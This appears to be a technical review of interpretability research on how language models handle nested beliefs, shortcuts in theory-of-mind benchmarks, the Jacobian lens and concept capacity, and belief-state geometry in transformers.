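*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* tests second-order belief with prompts in which, for example, Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is really red. The model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The right answer is blue, and guessing between the two colours would be right half the time.

| Qwen2.5 model and prompt | Accuracy |
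|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.09 |
| 7B base, with solved examples | 0.11 |
| 14B base, with solved examples | 0.37 |
| 7B and 14B base, with the two steps spelled out | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.94 |

A score of 0.09 is far worse than guessing because the base model nearly always gives the real colour. Base models of every size up to 32 billion parameters failed in this way. Instruction-tuned models smaller than about 7 billion parameters also failed, but the largest models made no errors.

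The prompts that spelled out the steps asked first for Ben's belief and then for Anna's view of it. Their success shows that the base models can use the information in the text when prompted to, but it doesn't show that they can nest one belief inside another in a single pass, because the prompts had already divided the problem. In this task the second step has the same answer as the first, so a model could succeed by repeating its first answer.

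The researchers repeated the test with a story in which one character moves an object while another is away. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.97. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.88 on the first version to between 0.57 and 0.65, and its answers depended mostly on the order in which the story mentioned the two places.

In both versions, Anna is right about what Ben thinks, so a model can get the right answer by ignoring "Anna thinks" and answering the first-order question "What does Ben think?"

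### Effective order

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in widely used tests. A fourth-order question might be "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched someone move the cake, and each knew the others were watching, the answer is simply where the cake went.

They define a question's effective order by going through its chain one person at a time. For each shortened chain, they find the latest event that determines the answer, then count the different events. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carol see a blue cup together. Carol leaves, and Anna and Ben watch someone paint it green. Then Ben leaves, and Anna secretly paints it red.

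| Chain | Event that determines the answer | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna paints the cup alone | red |
| Anna, Ben | Anna and Ben watch the painting | green |
| Anna, Ben, Carol | All three see the cup | blue |

Three different events determine the answers, so a question about the full chain has an effective order of three. If all three people had stayed for everything, the effective order would be one.

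In existing tests, few questions require as many events as their wording suggests. The effective order matched the number of nested beliefs in 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions, 6.6% of ExploreToM's second-order questions about locations, and 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a test designed for deep nesting. The fourth-order Hi-ToM questions had an average effective order of 2.07. The most common reason for the mismatch was that an added character had seen the same event as the others. In other cases, characters left at different times but nobody moved the object in between, or one sentence stated several levels of belief at once.

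#### Questions that require every level

HopToM, a later test by You et al., has 1,000 questions whose effective order equals their depth. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly when they replied without reasoning first.

| Order | Average of four models | GPT-6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 44.6 | 62.0 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
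| 4 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 36.0 | 11.7 |

The comparison is unfair to the 20 human participants, because they could not reread the stories. Their results still show how much shortcuts help. They scored 41.7% on fourth-order questions with shortcuts.

The models' scores also depend heavily on how they answer. With reasoning enabled, the four models averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. When the researchers offered seven possible answers, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy across all the questions about the written narratives rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. Claude could have eliminated some options, but the wrong ones came from the same story, so elimination alone probably can't explain such a large rise. Claude may therefore be able to track the perspectives despite its low scores on open questions.

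You et al. also divided the work between a model and a program. In their method, HopTrace, the model turns the story into records of who saw each event and who knew about it, and the program searches those records separately for each shortened chain. With reasoning enabled, this raised accuracy to 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth. On a subset of 90 questions, replacing the model's records with correct ones raised accuracy from 73.1% to 100%. The program applies the same rule that defines the right answers, so a perfect score is unsurprising, but it indicates that the remaining errors came from the model's records.

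#### Networks trained only on first-order questions

Shortcuts may also explain how transformers trained only on first-order questions can answer higher-order ones. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained small transformers from scratch on stories in which characters leave a room one by one, sometimes moving an object as they go. The training questions were all first-order, and the networks answered nearly all first-order questions correctly. They also scored well above chance on second- and third-order questions, which Wang and Wang interpret as spontaneous generalisation.

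In these stories, the answer to a nested question is always the belief of one of the people named in the question. If Anna was still in the room when Ben left, she knows where Ben thinks the object is, so the answer is Ben's belief. Otherwise, the answer is Anna's own belief about where it is. A network that answered "What does Anna think?" instead of "What does Anna think Ben thinks?" would often be right.

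Four characters form 12 ordered pairs, and in four of these the first person saw the second leave. Anna's own belief is the right answer for the other eight pairs, or two-thirds of cases. For the four pairs, it is still right by chance a third of the time, because there are three containers and the story assigns beliefs at random. Anna's own belief is therefore the right answer in 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 77.8%, of cases.

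| Characters | Pairs where one saw the other leave | Network's second-order accuracy | Always giving the first person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 78.7% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 7 | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| 6 | 7 | 65.9% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 9 | 55.8% | 80.0% |

The networks did not follow this rule consistently, or they would have scored higher in the last three rows. But ignoring the nesting would have worked about as well as the networks did, or better, in every case, so scores above chance are not evidence that they learned to nest beliefs. The largest networks, with 1.1 billion parameters, levelled off above 80%, still close to the rule's score.

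### The slot and the router in nested beliefs

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* tests second-order beliefs with the same interventions that identified the value slot, which holds a colour, and the router, which selects a frame. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace that controlled answers about first-order beliefs had 90% of its usual effect on answers about second-order beliefs. A subspace learned on second-order beliefs had its full effect on first-order ones. The model therefore seems to use the same value slot for both.

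The slot may just be the model's ordinary code for a colour word, so this would be surprising only if we expected nested beliefs to have their own code for colours. The second-order prompts may also have had the shortcut described above, in which case the model could have been answering a question about Ben alone.

The evidence for the router avoids the shortcut because it comes from stories about deception with three colours. For instance, the cup might be red and Ben might believe it is green, while Anna wrongly thinks Ben believes it is blue. The colour in the nested belief then differs from both the real colour and the one Ben believes. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, neither the router for the nested belief nor the router for the first-order belief could replace the other, with a transfer of 0.00 in both directions. Their closest directions were about 70 degrees apart, and copying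 a router did not also copy the donor's colour.

The two results come from different models, one each, so no single model has yet been found to have both a shared slot and a separate router for second-order belief. The paper presents both results as preliminary, but it also describes nesting in the model as "a flat re-application of one-level machinery". The shared slot fits that description. A router that can't do the first-order router's work fits it less well, because reapplying the same machinery should involve some of the same parts.

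### Past beliefs and paintings inside beliefs

The evidence is broader for other combinations of frames. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues tested phrases such as "Alice used to believe", which places a belief in the past. They compared each combined frame with the simpler one it builds on, in this case a present belief.

| Combined frame | Transfer between slots | Transfer between routers | Model families |
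|---|---|---|---|
| Past belief | 0.90 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Photograph of a painting | 0.89 | up to 0.02 | 2 |
| Painting inside a belief | 0.97 | up to 0.02 | 3 |

In all four cases, the frames share a slot but have separate routers. For past beliefs, the slot figure comes from only one model, but the router result holds in both model families. Steele and colleagues had to reword the prompts about a painting of a photograph before the model could answer them reliably.

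Steele and colleagues conclude that the model creates a new router for each combined frame, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether that router is new or consists of existing parts. A past belief and a present belief are both beliefs, so copying a signal for "belief" from one to the other would change nothing. A search for whatever switches the answer between them may therefore miss that signal and find only the part that marks the past. The result would look the same whether the model combined "belief" with "past" or had a separate router for "used to believe".

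#### "Might believe"

Capable models almost always gave the right colour for most combined frames, including "once said", "no longer believes" and "would believe if the lights were on", but they often failed on possibility. Given one sentence stating that someone might believe the cup is blue and another stating that the person believes it is red, the models gave the possible colour in only 4 to 62% of cases, depending on the model. They mostly answered with the colour the person actually believed.

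Steele and colleagues interpret this as a failure to keep the possible belief separate from the actual one. The wording may partly explain the result. "She might believe it is blue" usually means that the speaker isn't sure what she believes, so a reader could reasonably discard it after a plain statement that she believes it is red. "She could have believed it was blue" would avoid this problem, because it describes a past possibility that is consistent with her actually believing it is red.

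### Three levels and beyond

Researchers have not yet traced a circuit for third-order belief. The closest work is a set of interventions by You and colleagues on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. These interventions test which parts of a story matter, but they don't identify the attention heads or subspaces involved.

One experiment blocked the question and answer tokens from attending to a chosen paragraph. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that determined the full chain lowered the natural log of the answer's probability by an average of 16.7 for Gemma and 12.1 for Qwen, which means the probability fell by a factor of at least 180,000. Hiding all the paragraphs for the shorter chains lowered the log probability by only 1.2 for Gemma and 0.25 for Qwen. The models seem to use the relevant paragraph directly instead of first retrieving Anna's belief and then Ben's within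 it.

Two things weaken this conclusion. The intervention blocked attention only from the question and answer, so the model could have worked out some of the perspectives while reading and stored the results in the relevant paragraph. Also, most correct answers probably came from questions with shortcuts. On questions with more than one level, both models were right only 10% of the time without a shortcut, compared with 64% and 56% with a shortcut.

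At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter chain. In these cases, the paragraph for the shorter chain usually had the largest effect on the model's answer, and the right paragraph had almost none. At second order, most wrong answers gave the last-named person's own belief. This shortcut gives the right answer every time in the test with Ben's blue cup.

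In another experiment, the researchers took pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name and copied activations between them, layer by layer. Information about the changed person moved directly from the name to the last token, at similar depths whether the name came first, second or third. Copying activations at the other names had little effect. A mechanism that handles one person at a time might pass information along the chain of names, but it could also collect all three names first and then use them in turn. The researchers note that their interventions don't rule out intermediate nested representations.

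### Testing for recursion

A model could answer nested questions with a separate router for each phrase, with one router made of reusable parts, or with a recursive mechanism that repeats the same step at each level. Swapping one person at a time would help to distinguish these possibilities, for example in a prompt that states four nested beliefs about a cup, each with a different colour.

| | Ben thinks it is | Dan thinks it is |
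|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks | blue | green |
| Carol thinks | brown | white |

The original question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks, so the answer is blue. The donor question is what Carol thinks Dan thinks about a hat, and it uses different colours. Researchers would use DAS to learn one subspace for the first person and another for the second, and would leave the pairs Carol–Ben and Anna–Dan out of the training prompts.

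If the router has reusable parts, copying the first person's subspace should change the answer to brown, and copying the second person's should change it to green. If each phrase has its own router, neither swap should reliably produce these colours, because neither question contains "Carol thinks Ben thinks" or "Anna thinks Dan thinks". Copying the whole router should still produce white.

Brown and green answers would be evidence that the representation has parts, but not that the model uses them recursively, because it could combine "Anna" and "Ben" into one address and look it up in a single step, as Llama-3-70B seems to do with Carla and the cup. To test for recursion, researchers would need stories like the one about the repainted cup, in which the model has to infer each perspective. A recursive mechanism should select what Anna knows before it retrieves Ben's view from within it.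 Changing Anna to someone else should then stop affecting the answer at an earlier layer than changing Ben. The attention heads that carry out the second step should also carry out a third when the question adds Carol, even if researchers identified those heads using only two-level questions.

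## How does a model keep several concepts active at once?

Nested beliefs multiply the values that a model has to keep available. "Several concepts at once" can mean at least three things, and researchers have studied them separately:

- **Several values for one object.** A cup is red in reality, blue in Anna's belief and green in a painting.
- **Several unspoken concepts.** A model copies a sentence about a painting while its activations also encode citrus fruit, which the sentence never mentions.
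- **Several hypotheses about a text.** After the words "Do not make", a model has to allow for both an instruction manual and a forum post.

### Several values for one object

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues gave one object a different colour in each of one to four frames and asked about every frame. Qwen2.5-3B was right 95% of the time with one frame, 93% with two, 85% with three and about 90% with four. A model that picked one of the colours in the prompt at random would have fallen from 100% to 25%. Falcon3-3B was less accurate but showed no steady decline either. Pythia-2.8b performed at chance, so its results don't measure capacity.

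Steele and colleagues contrast this with matching objects to their attributes, which models do less well as the number of objects grows. Four frames may be too few to reveal a similar decline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by order failed mainly in the middle of lists of 20 pairs, and a list of four has few middle positions.

Larger models can handle many more values. GPT-4.1, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and other large models made no errors with eight objects that each had a real and a painted colour when the prompt stated all 16 colours. Other prompts gave a rule for working out the painted colours. For example, the painting might show every blue thing as green, so the model has to find the cup's real colour and then change it. With eight objects, the stronger models still got 90 to 100% of these colours right, but Llama-8B got only 31%. The work needed to derive each value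 seems to matter more than the number of values.

Each stated colour can stay at its own token until attention retrieves it, so these tests don't show that all 16 colours are active together. But in the three small models, two colours were active at the same token. After "Consider the cup", the logit lens gave both the real and the painted colour higher scores than colours the prompt didn't mention. The eight attention heads that contributed most to one colour were all different from the eight that contributed most to the other. The models therefore raised the two scores by separate routes, before any question had selected one of the colours.

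### Thinking of one thing while writing another

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write out a given sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations at each word of the sentence matched a direction for aquariums, and compared this with how closely they matched directions for other unrelated words.

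In all the models, the match was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about". In most, it was above the level for unrelated words even after the instruction not to think about aquariums. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the concept faded to the baseline by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the words the model wrote. In the Claude 3 models, it was still present at the last layer, which suggests they were closer to writing the word.

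Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as telling it to think about them. The difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller, or absent, for pairs of statements such as "There is such a thing as aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums". The effect therefore depends on an instruction or incentive, not just on a negative word.

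### The Jacobian lens

Lindsey's method can only look for a word the researcher has chosen in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists whichever words a model's activations favour.

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do to a vector from a middle layer:

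J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and token t would change the final vector at the same token or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this derivative over tokens in 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J_ℓ. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, rescaling the result and multiplying it by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

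The averaging removes the part of each effect that depends on the prompt. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 raises the score for "orange" by 2 in half of the prompts and by 4 in the rest, so the average is 3. Raising the second by 1 raises the score by 3 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 in the rest, so the average is 0. Without the rescaling, the lens gives the activation (2, 5) a score of 3 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 6 for "orange". The second number doesn't affect this score, though it may matter a great deal in a particular prompt.

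This procedure gives each word a direction. There are more words than dimensions, so combinations of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually up to 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that these limited combinations can produce.

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens listed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens listed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

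The model also uses these concepts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the spider, which the prompt doesn't name. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

The lens does not show how concepts relate to frames. If it listed both "blue" and "red" for the cup sentence, a reader could not tell from the list which colour Anna believes the cup is.

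A result from Gurnee and colleagues helps to interpret Lindsey's experiment. When they told models to ignore a concept, it appeared in the lens output less often than when they told models to think about it, but more often than when the prompt didn't mention it. However, a bare mention could activate the concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. As in most of the white-bear studies, naming the concept in the prompt may activate it, and the instruction to ignore it may only partly counteract this.

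### How many concepts fit?

At a typical token in the middle layers, about 25 word directions contributed more to the activation than random directions would. Together, these directions explained at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at "a few dozen concepts".

But 25 directions may represent fewer than 25 concepts, since related words appear together. After the model had read only "shark", the lens already listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To measure capacity more directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many of them appeared in the lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far appeared across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words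 all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering each word. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the top 25 within a few words.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also consider 25 too high, because several words may describe the same object or scene. They estimate one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total, compared with the three or four items people are usually thought to hold in working memory. Both helped develop global workspace theory, which gave the J-space study its name. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes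 it available to all of them.

Dehaene and Naccache see many parallels between this workspace and the J-space, but also differences. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, which they say remains to be fully demonstrated in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues later found partial evidence of this all-or-nothing entry by blending the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it was usually close to one country or the other. Feedback loops sustain the contents of the human workspace, and an ordinary transformer has none within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is not fully independent, since they discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, which added experiments in response. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective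 experience.

The number of concepts measured also depends on the method. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeated the word-list test on other models and counted the words in two ways. The two counts were 0.7 and 2.0 words for Qwen3.6-27B, and 2.4 and 4.9 for Ouro-2.6B, which is a tenth of its size. The paper concludes that these figures measure what the lens can read rather than what the models remember. The lens finds information through its average effect on the output, so it may miss information that is stored but not in use. Anna's colour could be stored but unused at its own token until the model is asked about it.

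### What the model loses without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space does by removing the ten strongest word directions at every token, over a range of middle layers. They kept the direction for any word among the ten most likely to come next, to avoid simply blocking the answer.

| Little or no loss | Large loss |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions that require two steps |
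| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without options |
| Judging sentiment | Translating and summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets and decoding a simple cipher |

Removing the directions over the widest range of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Performance on the other tasks in the right-hand column fell well below that of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, though the text remained fluent. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it didn't have to hold the written steps internally.

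Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning depends on the J-space and that more automatic processing does not. Another possible explanation is that removing the J-lens directions simply makes words harder to produce, since the J-lens defines those directions by their effect on words. This would also fit the table, because every task on the left lets the model choose between options or copy from a passage, while those on the right require it to produce its own answer. The mathematics result counts against this explanation, because writing out the steps requires more words.

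A more targeted experiment avoids the problem. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So the model must have represented the language in at least two forms, one for naming and reasoning and another for continuing the text.

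#### Avoiding a word

Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment on suppression. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the later middle layers made Claude less likely to write "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier middle layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but Claude failed to avoid France about five times as often. Claude apparently had to represent the word before it could avoid it, so a mechanism that deleted the concept early would have made this kind of suppression worse.

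### Why removing one direction can change nothing

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that Ouro-2.6B kept all 42 of its correct answers when researchers removed one concept's direction in the second of its four loops, but only 6 when they removed ten directions there. When they removed the single direction in loops two to four, 71% of the answers stayed correct. So the model used the concept but could recover from losing it once. The researchers could follow the recovery because Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each loop readable as a prediction.

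When a concept is swapped in the second loop alone, later loops can recover the original by recomputing it from the information that remains. This swap changed 21% of answers as intended, compared with 38% for a swap in all the remaining loops. When it failed, the new answer still reached a median rank of 7 among all possible words by the end of the second loop, but it fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

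Suppose the prompt asks for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Deleting "Italy" could leave "Italian", "Rome" and "boot" in the activations, and the next loop could use these to infer Italy again. The wider ablation removed the ten word directions that best reconstructed the activation at each layer and token. These probably included several of the clues, and because they were removed at every token, attention could not easily recover them from elsewhere in the prompt. This may be why so few answers survived.

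Removing the directions for ten random words left 87 to 97% of answers intact in the models tested, so the damage from removing the ten words that best fit the activation did not come just from losing ten dimensions. But the random words probably account for much less of the activation than the best-fitting ones. A stricter control would remove an equally large part of the activation along unrelated directions.

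Qwen3.6-27B, which runs each layer only once, kept 72% of its answers after losing the single direction and 64% after losing ten. Removing only one direction can therefore greatly understate how much a model relies on a concept, especially when later computation can rebuild that concept.

### Several hypotheses about a text

In the rest of this section, "beliefs" refers to the model's own uncertainty, not beliefs it attributes to someone. When the text so far could come from either a manual or a forum post, a model has to divide its confidence between them, because the two would continue differently.

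In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of uncertainty with sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and produces tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. Theirs had three states, so the best possible predictor needs a probability for each. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. A corner means certainty about one state, and the centre means all three are equally likely. Each new token moves the point, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

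In the final activations of a one-layer transformer trained on these sequences, the researchers found almost the same fractal, and they traced how the model builds it. For each earlier token, attention adds a vector pointing towards one corner of the triangle, with exponentially less weight for more distant tokens. This produces a different fractal, because adding only approximates the correct rule for combining evidence. For example, suppose a state starts with a probability of 1/3, and each of three tokens alone would raise it to 0.6. Adding the three increases gives 1/3 + 3 × (0.6 − 1/3), or about 1.13, which is impossible for a probability. The sum again needs a nonlinear step after it, and here the MLP provides that step by reshaping the result into the right pattern.

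#### Combining several sources

Ray, Riechers and Shai, of the research group Simplex, extended this to text that could come from several sources. Their simplest case has two coins, one of which someone secretly picks and keeps flipping. Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40%, and each is equally likely at the start. After two heads, the probability that it is coin A is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80

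If the next flip is tails, the probability falls to 0.57. A predictor therefore has to keep tracking the less likely coin, because later flips may make it more likely.

When each source also has hidden states, the predictor needs one set of probabilities for the source and another for the states within each source. The theory combines them by multiplication:

belief = (w_A b_A, w_B b_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the probabilities of the two sources, and b_A and b_B are the state probabilities if that source is the right one. Suppose w_A is 0.75, w_B is 0.25, b_A is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and b_B is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The belief is (0.45, 0.225, 0.075, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15). As the evidence for A grows, A's triangle expands and B's shrinks towards a point, so each traces out a cone.

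Ray and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from two such sources and found both cones. A linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs had an R² of about 0.985 on new sequences, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. The activations also contained more than the next prediction requires. Two numbers are enough to specify the probabilities of the three possible tokens, but the combined beliefs have five dimensions. This is good evidence that the models keep both hypotheses available in one vector, though a linear readout doesn't show that they use all of that information. The pattern was clearest in models trained from small initial weights, so other models may represent the same beliefs less clearly.

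#### Steering along a curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a related geometry in a model trained on ordinary text. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right mean and spread. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

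Adding half the average difference between the activations for 300 and 700 moved the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500, but left the predictions far too spread out. Following the curve instead kept the spread much closer to 100.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the activation is (1, 0) for a mean of 300, (0.71, 0.71) for 500 and (0, 1) for 700. These points lie on a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 is (0.5, 0.5), which is in the right direction for 500 but lies inside the circle. If the model uses the distance from the centre to set how narrow its predictions are, it will predict the right mean but too wide a spread.

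The straight line may still lead to a sensible belief, though not the one the researchers wanted. In the triangles and cones, the point halfway between two certainties represents both as equally likely. An equal mixture of distributions centred on 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. The steered model may therefore be representing this mixture. If so, its predictions should have two peaks, near 300 and 700. A single wide peak at 500 would count against this explanation.

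Something similar happens without steering. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.
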